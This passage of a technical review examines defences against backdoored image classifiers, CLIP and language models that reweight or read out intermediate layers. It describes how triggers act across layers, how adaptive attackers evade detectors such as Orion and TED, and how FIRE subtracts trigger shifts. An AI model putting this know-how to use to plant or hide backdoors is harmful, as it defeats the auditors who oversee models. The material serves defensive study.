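Reweighting carries over only partly. A transformer's class scores are a sum of contributions from its layers, so a defender can change how much each layer counts without training any readouts. But the early layers are less useful as a substitute for the later ones. In CLIP, a model that matches images to text, the early layers add almost nothing to the answer directly. In the language models studied most closely, the trigger registers in the early layers and changes the output mainly in the last one. Nobody seems to have measured how many correct answers reweighting restores in a language model.

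### A class score is a sum of parts

Each layer of a transformer adds updates to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. An attention step, made up of several attention heads that run in parallel, moves information between positions, such as image patches or words. A feed-forward block (MLP) then processes each position separately.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, wrote this sum out for CLIP. CLIP turns images and captions into lists of numbers in a shared space. To classify a picture, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "An image of a dog", and CLIP picks the class whose caption is most similar to the picture. Let $t_c$ be the caption's list for class $c$, scaled to length one, and let $P$ be the matrix that maps the image encoder's result into the shared space. The class score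 is then proportional to

$$s_c = \langle P z_0, t_c\rangle + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \langle P a_l, t_c\rangle + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \langle P m_l, t_c\rangle,$$

where $z_0$ is the starting value of the class token, and $a_l$ and $m_l$ are the updates that layer $l$'s attention step and MLP add to it. The angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Each $a_l$ is itself a sum with one term per head.

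The split is exact except for layer normalisation, which rescales by a factor that depends on the whole sum. If the defender fixes that factor at the value it had for the given image, the parts add up exactly.

Reweighting means multiplying each part $r_k$ by a weight $u_k$:

$$S_c = \sum_k u_k \langle P r_k, t_c\rangle.$$

When every weight is 1, the model produces its normal output, and setting a weight to 0 removes the corresponding part. The captions already provide a direction for each class, so the defender doesn't need internal classifiers.

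These weights are closely related to the layer weights used for image classifiers. The logit lens at layer $\ell$ reads the sum of everything added up to that layer. If the defender adds up the logit-lens scores with layer weights $w_\ell$, the part added by layer $j$ counts once for every readout at or after it, so its total weight is

$$u_j = \sum_{\ell \geq j} w_\ell.$$

With five layers and equal layer weights, the parts get weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. A later part can't get more weight than an earlier one unless some layer weights are negative. Layer weights can therefore turn down the late layers, but they can't turn down one early layer on its own or adjust a single head, while scaling the parts directly can do both.

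Either way, the defender changes only the final sum. Gandelsman and colleagues distinguish a component's direct effect on that sum from its indirect effect through later layers. If an early head passes the trigger's signal to a late one, removing the early head's direct contribution does not change the late head's contribution.

### In CLIP, the useful choice is between late components

Gandelsman and colleagues measured direct effects by replacing parts with their average over many images, so that they contributed the same amount to every picture. They did this in three CLIP models without known backdoors. Replacing all the MLP parts lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a large photo collection, only slightly:

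| Model | Normal accuracy | MLP parts replaced |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 70.2% | 67.0% |
| ViT-L-14 | 75.3% | 74.1% |
| ViT-H-14 | 78.0% | 76.3% |

Replacing the attention parts of all but the last four layers also made little difference. Accuracy collapsed only when those in the last four were replaced as well.

So a defender who shifts weight to CLIP's early layers gets almost no usable information about the object from them, at least when reading them by comparison with captions. A classifier trained on those layers' activations might extract more, because the layers may encode the object in a form that the captions don't match.

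*A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of decomposition to backdoored models and found that triggers also act in late layers. Triggers confined to a small patch mainly affected attention heads, concentrated in the last layer. Triggers spread over the whole image mainly affected MLPs in several late layers. Some heads in the last layer kept their ordinary roles, such as responding to colour or location.

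He et al. used these findings to build inference-time defences, which they report are effective. The defences detect infected heads and either repair their contributions or reject images for which too many heads are infected.

Repairing individual heads can restore a label, as an invented example shows. Suppose a cat picture has a patch trigger. The healthy parts of CLIP contribute a total of 2.0 towards "cat", but two infected heads in the last layer contribute 5.0 towards "dog", so CLIP answers "dog". Replacing the outputs of those two heads with their averages over clean images, which contribute perhaps 0.1 towards "dog", makes "cat" win by 1.9. Removing the whole last layer would also remove its healthy heads. If they supplied 1.5 of the 2.0, "cat" would win by only 0.5, and a harder picture might get the wrong label.

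Gandelsman and colleagues improved CLIP's accuracy with a similar operation, though without an attacker. In the Waterbirds dataset, the background can mislead a model about the type of bird. When they removed the heads associated with the background, accuracy on the group of images where CLIP did worst rose from 48% to 73%. But they knew what the misleading cue was, whereas a defender facing an unknown trigger has to find the infected heads from their behaviour alone.

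For image-wide triggers, the two studies together suggest a simple experiment to test whether a defender could disable the trigger by replacing all of the MLPs' direct contributions with averages. If these triggers act mainly through the MLPs, and clean accuracy barely depends on those contributions, the replacement could work and lower clean accuracy by only one to three percentage points. It would fail if the infected MLPs also influenced the late attention heads, which is quite possible.

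Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) argue in *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning* that CLIP is vulnerable mainly because it encodes features beyond those that predict the classes in a dataset. The attack in *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) exploits such features by manipulating concepts the model has already learned, without adding a trigger to the input. A head that responds to such a concept may be functioning normally, so a search for heads that behave oddly could miss it.

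### When the trigger reaches the class token

Ordinary vision transformers also predict from the class token, so it matters how early the trigger reaches it. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* measured this in 12-block models. At each layer, the researchers added the trigger's average shift to the activations of clean images, the reverse of the correction they used to restore labels. If adding the shift to the class token alone makes the model predict the target class for clean images, the class token must represent the trigger at that depth.

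This did almost nothing in the early layers. Then the attack success rate rose sharply within two or three layers, at a depth that varied by attack. For SSBA, an attack whose trigger depends on the image, the rise came at layer 5 or 6 on all three datasets. For BadNets on two other types of vision transformer, it came only in the last few layers.

The image patches carry the signal earlier. For fixed triggers, adding the shift to every token worked from the first layers onwards. When only the class token is corrected, the patches could still pass the trigger on. This may also explain why correcting that token alone restored only 22.8% of labels on CIFAR-10, compared with 70.6% for correcting all tokens.

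A readout from the class token is safe only in the layers before the trigger reaches that token. Under BadNets, those layers make up most of the network, much as in the backdoored VGG-16. Under SSBA, they make up roughly the first half, and the class token may hold little information about the object by that point. Vilas and colleagues found that the true class rises in the ranking only gradually from block to block, and CLIP's direct evidence comes from the last four attention layers. These results are from different models, so the range of usable layers might be wider in some of them. Reading the patches instead wouldn't obviously help, since they carry the trigger from the start.

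### Language models register a trigger early and act on it late

The most detailed work on language models uses Gaperon, a family of French and English models. Its developers planted harmless backdoors during pre-training. Three Latin words make the model continue an English text in French, and another three make it switch to German.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to find where in the layers information about the trigger forms. They ran the model on a real trigger, saved its internal values, and inserted some of them into a run with a fake trigger of the same length. If this made a continuation in the target language more likely, the inserted values carried information about the trigger. In models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, that information formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers.

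In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model, which has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. They measured how far French words outscored English ones, and expressed each component's effect as a share of the gap in this score between a triggered run and one with the trigger scrambled by noise.

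- In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads gather the trigger's parts at the last position of the prompt. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the total effect.
- Through the middle layers, the signal persists at that position, but it doesn't look like French. Simple readouts that had learned to tell French from English classified the triggered text as English, most clearly in layers 17 to 26.
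- In the last layer, the MLP turns the signal into high scores for French words. It accounts for about 63% of the effect.

Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the hidden signal is orthogonal to the model's usual direction for French, so it changes numbers that don't affect the language readouts. They are cautious about this because the French direction itself is unstable in layers 16 to 29. The patching results are firmer. Disrupting the last position at any layer stopped the switch to French.

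Other backdoors also show up most clearly in the late layers. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) built a monitor that measures how unusual each layer's update to the residual stream is compared with 200 clean examples. They tested it on models fine-tuned to give negative or refusing answers when a trigger appears, using seven attacks per behaviour. The table gives the average detection score for each third of the network (0.5 is chance).

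| Model | Early | Middle | Late | Best single layer was late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 4 of 14 cases |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 9 of 14 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 11 of 14 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 10 of 14 |

An older example in *Apple of Sodom* (2022) fits this pattern. The summary token of a backdoored sentence encoder attended strongly to the trigger word "cf" in the last four layers, while a clean model's summary token never did.

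Patching can point to early layers and the monitor to late ones without contradiction. Patching finds the layers where information about the trigger is present, even if it occupies only a few of the thousands of numbers in the residual stream, while the monitor finds the layers whose updates look abnormal. The model may need only a small change to recognise three words but a large one to redirect its answer. This explanation is only plausible, because the two methods were applied to different models with different backdoors, and Llama-3's strongest signal was most often in the middle layers.

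### What this implies for layer weights

Kulumba and colleagues present the blind language readouts as a warning that a defence looking for signs of French in the middle layers would find none. The same result is encouraging for recovering answers, because a readout trained on clean text predicts "English" in the middle layers while the output is French, much as the fourth internal classifier in the VGG-16 predicted "cat" while the output was "dog". A defender who compared the readout with the output would notice the disagreement.

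But it's a modest success. The prompt is in English, so the readout may only reflect the language of the text so far. And a defender who knows that the next word should be English still doesn't know which English word it should be.

The obvious next step is to turn down the last layer's MLP, but the 63% figure doesn't measure how well that would work. The researchers measured it by inserting the MLP's output from a triggered run into a corrupted one. Removing that output from a triggered run could leave more or less of the French than the figure suggests. Turning down the last layer may also damage normal text, because the layer handles the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way.

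Once the trigger's signal has become French, it is too late to separate the trigger from the language. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's numbers into many features, only a few of them active at a time. They removed the features linked to the trigger and measured how often triggered prompts still led to French. At layer 15, the rate fell from 0.82 to 0.03. Removing features after the last layer didn't help, and the rate went from 0.71 to 0.77. They think the features at that point reflect a language choice the model has already made.

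Editing the residual stream at layer 15 changes what the next 16 layers compute. Reweighting leaves those computations unchanged and can only discount their results, so the success at layer 15 doesn't show that layer weights would work. A better argument for reweighting is that the failure after layer 31 concerns individual features of the final state. A defender who discounts the whole last update and reads the state before it doesn't need to find the trigger's features.

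Antoun and colleagues also found that detecting a trigger is much easier than controlling its effect. Some attention features at layer 15 identified triggered prompts perfectly, but removing them had no effect on the language. This is a reason not to weight layers by how well they detect the trigger.

The defender can't simply remove the heads that carry the trigger either. Lasnier and colleagues compared the ten heads most involved in the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing a language normally. The two lists shared between three and six heads (0.18 to 0.43 when divided by the number of distinct heads in both lists). Removing the shared heads made the model much worse at predicting German text, with or without the trigger, but had no clear effect on French in the two larger models.

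No fixed set of depth weights is likely to suit every language model. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), adding new backdoors to an already backdoored model moved the layers most important to the backdoor from layer 18 to layer 4. Disabling single attention heads in such critical layers lowered attack success by 38% to 60%, whereas no single head in Gaperon's early layers had much effect. The two experiments measured different quantities, but they suggest that some backdoors depend on a few heads and others on many.

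### Why subtracting early layers can strengthen a backdoor

One established way of combining layers in language models gives early layers a negative weight. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, introduced it to make models more truthful. It compares the final layer $N$ with an earlier layer $M$ and scores each possible next word $x$ by

$$\log q_N(x) - \log q_M(x),$$

where $q_N$ and $q_M$ are the logit-lens probabilities at the two layers. In their example, an early layer already gives "Seattle" a high probability, while the correct answer, "Olympia", gains probability in the later layers. Subtracting the early scores favours "Olympia". On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, this improved LLaMA models by 12 to 17 percentage points.

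In the sum, DoLa sets $w_N = 1$ and $w_M = -1$. Ignoring normalisation, this cancels the contributions of layers up to $M$ and keeps those of later layers at a weight of 1. That is sensible when the late layers add facts, but when they add the attacker's answer, their contributions should be removed instead.

Suppose an English text contains Gaperon's French trigger, and the two layers give these invented probabilities for the next word:

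| | "The" | "Le" |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier layer | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Final layer | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| DoLa's score | −2.48 | 3.81 |

The final layer already gives "Le" a log probability 2.89 higher than "The", and DoLa increases the gap to 6.29. Adding the earlier layer's log probabilities, rather than subtracting them as DoLa does, would make "The" score higher than "Le" if they were given a weight above about 0.85.

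Two of DoLa's other rules make this worse. First, it picks as $M$ the candidate layer whose predictions differ most from the final ones, and on a triggered prompt that may well be a layer that still favours the correct word. Second, it considers only words whose final probability is at least a tenth of the highest. Here the cut-off is 0.09, so "The" is excluded.

Subtraction can help if the backdoor takes effect before layer $M$. Suppose a trigger makes the model refuse, and the word "Sorry" has a probability of 0.90 at layer $M$ and 0.88 at the final layer, while a proper first word rises from 0.01 to 0.10. DoLa then gives "Sorry" a score of −0.02 and the proper word a score of 2.30, so the proper word ranks first. Whether to add or subtract an early layer depends on where the attacker's answer first appears, which the defender usually doesn't know.

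The closest thing to a direct test on language models is Decayed Contrastive Decoding, which uses this kind of contrast. *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers* (Tong et al., 2024) proposed it as a defense against triggers spread over several turns of a conversation. The method takes one of the last eight layers as the "amateur", the weaker predictor whose scores normally count against a word in contrastive decoding. The contrast is strongest for the first words of the reply and then fades exponentially, on the idea that once the reply has started well, the model can rely on its own text to continue well. How quickly the contrast fades also affects the trade-off between suppressing the backdoor and writing good text.

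The survey *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) explains the method differently, saying that backdoor effects are strongest in the final layers and that intermediate layers are more reliable. If that were the whole explanation, the method should add an intermediate layer's scores rather than subtract them. Subtracting makes more sense if the attacker's reply is already visible in the last eight layers before the output, as it could be in models where the backdoor acts in the middle layers. So the defence is evidence that combining layers can help against a backdoor, but it doesn't support giving earlier layers more weight.

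### Recovering a text is harder than recovering a label

Recovery accuracy needs a new definition for language models because a triggered prompt usually has many good answers, while a triggered image has one true label. The defender could compare the model's reply with what it writes without the trigger, or use questions with checkable answers. There seem to be no published results on either measure for layer reweighting in a language model.

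Attack success rate is an even worse measure of recovery for language models than for images. In the experiment described in *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, the trigger "Current Year: 2024" makes a version of Qwen2.5 reply that it is sorry and cannot help. Any defence that prevents this reply brings attack success to zero, even if the model then writes nonsense. Min and colleagues found that two defences that retrain the model left 11% to 24% of outputs incoherent. Their own monitor avoids incoherent outputs by withholding the answer, but it does not recover the correct one, and it also blocks about one clean prompt in seven.

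Errors also accumulate as a model generates text. If reweighting picked an acceptable word 99% of the time, and the errors were independent, about 37% of 100-word replies would contain no mistake. Real errors aren't independent, because a correct opening makes the rest easier to get right. Decayed Contrastive Decoding relies on this effect. However, the trigger stays in the prompt and can affect every new word.

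The late layers are also important for getting facts right. When Chuang and colleagues examined LLaMA's answer to a question about the first Nigerian Nobel laureate, predictions for words like "was" and "the" settled in the middle layers, while those for the name and the year kept changing until near the final layer. A defender who turns down the late layers might therefore get a fluent answer with the wrong name.

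Tasks with a few fixed answers, such as answering multiple-choice questions or classifying reviews as positive or negative, avoid most of these problems. For these tasks, the defender could train small internal classifiers on a few hundred clean examples, as with images, and count how many triggered inputs get their true label.

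## When does reweighting fail, and can an informed attacker defeat it?

Reweighting fails when the early layers can't identify the object, when the trigger controls those layers too, or when the defender trusts the wrong layers. An attacker who knows about the defence can try to cause any of these failures. In the only published test of Orion against such an attacker, the attacker got past the gate when the gate used the attacker's internal classifiers, but not when the defender had trained new ones. The test didn't measure whether Orion could still recover the correct labels.

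### What has to be true for reweighting to work

Take the rule that adds up the readouts' class scores. For an image $x$ with true class $y$, let

$$m_c^\ell(x) = s_y^\ell(x) - s_c^\ell(x)$$

be the margin by which readout $\ell$ prefers the true class to another class $c$. Adding the trigger lowers this margin by some amount $\delta_c^\ell(x)$. With layer weights $w_\ell$, the combined answer on the triggered image is correct exactly when

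$$\sum_\ell w_\ell \left[ m_c^\ell(x) - \delta_c^\ell(x) \right] > 0 \quad \text{for every class } c \neq y.$$

Suppose a readout scores "cat" higher than "dog" by 3 on an ordinary photograph. If the trigger lowers this margin by 1, the readout still helps to recover "cat", but if it lowers the margin by 5, the readout scores "dog" higher, as the attacker intends.

So reweighting needs three things:

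- The true class must be readable at some layer, which means that $m$ is positive there.
- The trigger must not have taken over at that layer, so $\delta$ must be smaller than $m$.
- The defender must give such layers enough weight without having seen any triggered images.

The last requirement is difficult because the defender can measure $m$ on clean images but can't measure $\delta$. The inequality must also hold for every wrong class, not just the target class. A trigger can defeat recovery by pushing the readouts towards a third class, which may be what happened under TaCT.

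### When the early layers can't identify the object

On a hard task, the early readouts may be too inaccurate to replace the output. The defender can check this before using the system by testing each readout on clean images it wasn't trained on.

Huang and colleagues note that the network may recognise difficult but ordinary images only in its deep layers, so the gate can also raise more false alarms.

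Readouts can also be inaccurate because the clean reference set is too small. To check for this, the defender could train them on half of the set and then on all of it. If accuracy is higher with the full set, more examples should help. If it is about the same, the layer probably doesn't hold the information in a form that a simple readout can use.

Testing on clean images doesn't catch every problem, though, because a readout can be accurate on those and still be wrong on triggered ones. For instance, the trigger may cover the part of the object that the readout relies on.

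### When the trigger takes over too early

If the trigger also controls the early readouts, they all predict the target class, as the output does. The image looks like an easy, ordinary example of that class, so the gate doesn't flag it. Even if it did, no set of positive layer weights could change the prediction.

This failure is the most dangerous because the defender sees nothing unusual. To detect it, they would need evidence from outside the network, such as a map that shows a stop sign where the classifier reports a speed limit sign.

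Such early takeover seems uncommon in the image classifiers that researchers have tested. In language models, information about a trigger can form in the first quarter of the layers, although it may not change the readouts there. Most of this evidence comes from attacks that weren't designed to defeat layer-based defences, so it may not apply to an attacker who controls training and wants the trigger to take over early.

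### When the defender trusts the wrong layers

Ahlers and colleagues measured how much the choice of depth matters for their own correction, which subtracts the trigger's average shift from the hidden features. They used known triggers to estimate that shift at five depths. The table gives recovery accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | After first layer | After block 1 | After block 2 | After block 3 | After block 4 |
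|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.1% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 91.3% | 78.6% |
| Blended | 93.0% | 90.2% | 78.8% | 67.6% | 50.6% |
| WaNet | 13.3% | 7.3% | 89.7% | 87.4% | 60.0% |
| Input-aware | 2.7% | 4.2% | 8.8% | 22.4% | 88.1% |

No single depth works for all four attacks. Across all seven attacks in the experiment, the best fixed depth (after block 2) recovers 72% of labels on average, compared with 88% if the defender could pick the best depth for each attack. The best depths were similar across datasets and networks, so they seem to depend mainly on the attack, which the defender doesn't know.

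The best layers for reading out labels may differ from the best layers for correction, because a correction needs a layer where the trigger already causes a consistent shift, while a readout works best where the trigger has had little effect. Still, a defender who fixes the layer weights in advance faces the same kind of problem.

Clean images may still give some guidance. Jebreel and colleagues' detector uses them to choose layers separately for whichever class the model predicts, so it doesn't need to know the target class in advance. With clean examples equal to 10% of the test set, it caught an average of 98.1% of triggered images on CIFAR-10 and all of them on traffic signs, and wrongly flagged 1.3% and 5.9% of ordinary images, respectively.

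A defender could try ignoring all readouts after those layers. Nobody seems to have tested whether this recovers correct labels, though. An attacker who controls training might also be able to make the backdoor take over at an earlier layer than the defender would estimate from clean images.

### Orion against an attacker who knows the defence

Huang and colleagues tested Orion against an attacker who trains the model together with internal classifiers, so that the classifiers' predictions on triggered images differ little from the model's output. The backdoor still worked on 99.24% of triggered images, and clean accuracy was 88.22%.

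They then ran Orion's detector on this model with two sets of internal classifiers. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of triggered images caught with the share of alarms that were correct:

| Internal classifiers | Detection F1 |
|---|---|
| Trained by the attacker | 6.7% |
| Trained by the defender on other clean data | 97.2% |

If the test contained equal numbers of ordinary and triggered images, as in the main experiments, an F1 of 6.7% means the detector caught only 3% to 4% of the triggered images. That is no better than the rate at which it is set to flag ordinary images, roughly 5%. With the defender's own classifiers, it caught at least 94% of the triggered images.

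The attacker's success may not have carried over because many readouts can fit the same clean images. A few hundred training images only partly determine how a readout with thousands of inputs responds to unusual features. The attacker can train the model so that the trigger pushes one set of readouts towards the target class, but the same change in the features may have little effect on another set.

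Huang and colleagues conclude that Orion can withstand such attacks as long as the defender has a private clean reference set. The result is encouraging, but they tested only one attack strategy, and not an attacker who prepares for many possible sets of readouts or one who makes the early layers less useful for recognising objects. It's also unclear whether the reference set has to be private, because the defender's classifiers came from a separate training run as well as different images, and the separate run alone might have been enough to withstand the attack.

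The 97.2% measures detection, not label recovery, so it doesn't show that recovery would also survive. Orion can detect triggered images without being able to relabel most of them, as with TaCT.

### Attacks that imitate ordinary images across layers

An attacker can weaken a defence that tracks predictions or features through the layers by poisoning the training data alone, without controlling training. *TED-LaST* studies attackers who poison the data in ways that weaken the model's link between the trigger and the target class. Triggered images then stay closer to ordinary images of that class through much of the network.

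This causes two problems for the original TED detector. TED learns what is normal from all classes together, so a triggered image can go undetected if its path through the layers would be normal for any class. TED also weights all layers equally, so the other layers can mask small differences in a few informative ones.

TED-LaST trains a separate detector for each predicted class, using 200 clean images per class. If $Q_{\ell,c}$ measures how clearly class $c$ separates from the others at layer $\ell$, the layer's weight is

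$$w_{\ell,c} = \frac{Q_{\ell,c} - Q_{\min,c}}{Q_{\max,c} - Q_{\min,c}},$$

so the layer with the clearest separation gets a weight of 1 and the one with the least gets 0.

These changes restored much of the lost performance against two existing attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch:

| Dataset and attack | F1 with TED | F1 with TED-LaST |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Adap-Blend | 69.4% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch | 79.3% | 92.9% |
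| Traffic signs, Adap-Blend | 95.4% | 96.7% |
| Traffic signs, Adap-Patch | 60.1% | 98.0% |

Some harder attacks, in which the same trigger can lead to different target classes, still reduced TED-LaST's score. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, it scored 85.6%, compared with 58.7% for TED.

Hiding the trigger can make the backdoor less reliable. On CIFAR-10, a plain attack in these tests succeeded on 99.8% of triggered images, while one that combined two ways of hiding succeeded on only 69.7%. On traffic signs, however, both succeeded on 100%, so hiding the trigger doesn't always have this effect.

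The results support using clean data to choose layer weights for detection, but recovering labels may be harder under these attacks. If a triggered image resembles the target class from the early layers onward, fewer readouts will favour its true class, and giving more weight to the layers that best reveal the trigger won't restore the missing evidence for that class.

### Would random readouts help?

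Orion's test suggests that a defender benefits from readouts the attacker can't predict. *Aegis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) takes this further by choosing its readouts at random, picking three to five of the available exits for each image. It answers from the first one that is confident enough, or from the deepest one it picked if none is.

This defense was designed against bit-flip attacks, in which an attacker changes a few bits of a model's parameters in a computer's memory. Ordinary early exit is predictable. In one network, more than 75% of images left through the same three exits, so an attacker who knew this could target those exits.

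The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over four datasets and two kinds of network, for attackers who knew about the exits and could flip 50 bits. The undefended networks had no exits. TBT and ProFlip insert backdoors, while TA-LBF changes the answer for one chosen image without a trigger.

| Attack | No defence | Fixed exits | Random exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBT | 80% | 72% | 41% |
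| TA-LBF | 82% | 93% | 31% |
| ProFlip | 88% | 75% | 37% |

Fixed exits gave little protection against these attackers and made TA-LBF more successful. Random exits did much better, but the attacks still succeeded up to 60.8% of the time in individual settings. Part of the improvement came from training the internal classifiers to tolerate flipped bits. The defence lowered clean accuracy by less than two percentage points.

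This doesn't carry over directly to a model that arrives with a backdoor, for two reasons. Wang and colleagues start with a clean model and train its internal classifiers before the attack, so those classifiers use features that the attacker hasn't influenced. Their attacker also needs several hours to flip 50 bits, so having to attack many exits at once makes the attack much harder. Someone who trains the model can change all its layers without this limit.

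Choosing readouts at random also helps only if most of them are safe. Suppose a network has 15 exits and the defence picks three. The chance that the trigger controls all three is about 2% if it controls the last five exits, and 48% if it controls the last 12. Even a safe exit has to be accurate and confident to recover the label, which Wang and colleagues didn't measure.

### How to test reweighting fairly

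Abad and colleagues found that only about 58% of the 183 defence papers they reviewed considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. Over 73% of the defences were tested on the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST or on CIFAR-10. Only about 20% of papers used ImageNet-1K, which is much harder. When the reviewers ran a selection of defences on ImageNet-1K, only one kept clean accuracy high while stopping the attacks.

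They recommend testing on varied attacks and models rather than just a large number of them. For reweighting, the attacks should include a simple patch, a change to the whole image, a trigger that differs between images, a trigger that works on only one class, and an attack designed to be hard to detect in the model's features. The models should include both convolutional networks and transformers, and at least one task should have many more than ten classes.

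The researchers should fix the readouts' positions, the layer weights and the gate's threshold before looking at any triggered images, as a real defender would have to. Abad and colleagues ran published defences with their default settings and found that attack success varied widely between datasets, so settings that work in one paper may not work elsewhere.

It would also help to report the best result that any fixed set of weights could have achieved with hindsight. If that result is poor, the readouts probably don't contain enough usable evidence. If it is good but the defender's weights do badly, the problem lies in choosing the layers.

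Evaluations should report both clean accuracy and recovery accuracy, because ignoring the late layers can raise one while lowering the other. A simple way to compare methods is to cap the loss of clean accuracy, for example at one percentage point, and report how many labels each method recovers within that limit. Evaluations should also include models without a backdoor.

A model can become much less accurate on one class without losing overall clean accuracy. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a repaired CIFAR-100 model whose attack success fell to 0.05% and whose clean accuracy rose by 0.72 percentage points, yet in each of three runs the worst-affected class lost 24 to 26 points. With 100 equally common classes, a loss of 25 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.25 points. That repair changed the model's parameters, but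 reweighting could have a similar effect on classes that the network recognises only in its late layers. Researchers should therefore report both accuracies for each class.

Researchers should also repeat their tests, because results can vary between runs. Abad and colleagues repeated one attack ten times and found that its success rate varied widely against more than half of the defences. Even for a single model, a recovery accuracy of 80% measured on 500 images has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. Internal classifiers take little compute to train, so researchers can easily repeat the test with different clean reference sets, but they should also train several backdoored models.

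Finally, the test needs an attacker who knows how the defender places, trains and combines the readouts. Running it once with the trained readouts kept secret and once with them revealed would measure how much the defence depends on secrecy. Any wrong label should count as a success for the attacker, not just the target class.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) is a good example of how to report tests against informed attackers. Its defence searches a language model's parameters for the trigger word, and it found the word in all 14 ordinary backdoors from two model families. The paper then describes several attackers who try to evade the defence, including two who succeed, and lists the selection rules that low-effort attacks defeated.

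## How does reweighting compare with other corrections that leave the weights alone?

Some other corrections have restored more labels than reweighting, but they usually also need examples of triggered inputs, a large image-generating model, or a second classifier that the attacker hasn't tampered with. They also act at a different point than reweighting does, by cleaning the input before the model processes it, editing the hidden features partway through, or checking the finished answer against another model.

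### Subtracting the trigger's effect

FIRE, the method of Ahlers and colleagues, relies on the idea that at some layer a trigger shifts the features of every image in roughly the same way. If the defender has $N$ images both with and without the trigger, the method takes three steps:

1. Run all the pairs up to layer $\ell$ and average the differences in their features:

$$\hat{b}_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_\ell(T(x_i)) - h_\ell(x_i)\right).$$

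2. Subtract this average shift from the features of a new triggered image, which gives $h_\ell(x) - \hat{b}_\ell$.
3. Run the remaining layers on the corrected features and take the most probable class.

Suppose a layer had only two features and the trigger raised the first by 4 on average. Subtracting 4 from that feature would change a triggered cat image's features from (6, 3) to (2, 3), and the later layers would process the result much as they would the original image. If the correction is accurate, the network can use its full depth on the image, which it can't do with reweighting.

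Ahlers and colleagues first tested FIRE with 100 pairs, each made up of a clean image and the same image with a known trigger added. They ran seven attacks on each of three models, two for CIFAR-10 and one for traffic signs. When they applied the correction at the best layer, recovery accuracy came within one percentage point of clean accuracy in 10 of the 21 cases in their table, although they write that it did so in over half. The worst case was the input-aware attack on traffic signs, where recovery accuracy was 84.1% and clean accuracy was 97.51%.

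As on CIFAR-10, the best layer depended mainly on the attack. For the Bpp attack on traffic signs, which reduces the precision of the image's colours, applying the correction after the first layer restored 0.4% of labels, while applying it after block 2 restored 85.0%. These results show what is possible when the trigger and the best layer are known, but a defender normally knows neither.

### FIRE with an unknown trigger

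FIRE can also work on a stream of inputs that a separate detector has flagged. Without pairs, the defender estimates the shift in two ways. One estimate is the difference between the average features of the flagged images and those of 100 clean images. The other compares the flagged images with blurred and recoloured copies of themselves. This assumes that blurring and recolouring damage the trigger more than the object. FIRE averages the two estimates and updates them with each flagged image. It then tries the correction one layer at a time, starting with the shallowest, and outputs the first answer that differs from the model's original one.

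Ahlers and colleagues compared this version with ShrinkPad and ZIP, two defences that clean the image. ShrinkPad shrinks the image and pads the border, while ZIP rebuilds it with a generative model. The table gives recovery accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The FTrojan attack hides its trigger in the image's frequencies.

| Attack | ShrinkPad | ZIP | FIRE, first triggered image | FIRE, tenth triggered image |
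|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 67.4% | 27.2% | 22.6% | 86.2% |
| Blended | 33.8% | 45.0% | 25.4% | 64.0% |
| WaNet | 65.6% | 33.6% | 17.6% | 71.4% |
| Input-aware | 62.4% | 40.2% | 24.6% | 72.1% |
| FTrojan | 78.9% | 61.0% | 29.4% | 67.7% |

By the tenth triggered image, FIRE did better than ZIP in all 21 cases and better than ShrinkPad in 19. On the first image, however, ShrinkPad did better than FIRE in 17 cases.

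The formula explains FIRE's weak start. On the first flagged image, the average of the flagged images is just that image. Write $h$ for its features, $\mu$ for the average of the clean images, and $h'$ for the features of the blurred copy. The corrected features are then

$$h - \tfrac{1}{2}(h - \mu) - \tfrac{1}{2}(h - h') = \tfrac{1}{2}\mu + \tfrac{1}{2}h'.$$

The image's own features cancel out, and the network classifies a mixture of an average clean image and a blurred copy. More images usually improve recovery, but under the input-aware attack on traffic signs, it fell from 71.2% on the first image to 61.9% on the tenth.

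Early exit and Orion's vote work as well on the first triggered image as on later ones. This matters when a car encounters a stop sign with a sticker on it, because the first triggered input may be the only one.

FIRE also depends on the detector. When 20% of the flagged images were clean, average recovery on the tenth image fell only from 72.8% to 68.5%. But it is optimistic to assume that the other 80% have a trigger. If a share $q$ of the flagged images do, and the rest are typical clean images, the difference between the two averages is only $q$ times the true shift. In the earlier example with one trigger per 1,000 images, about 2% of the flagged images were triggered, so the estimate would be about 2% of the true shift. The readouts used for reweighting don't have this problem because they learn from clean images alone.

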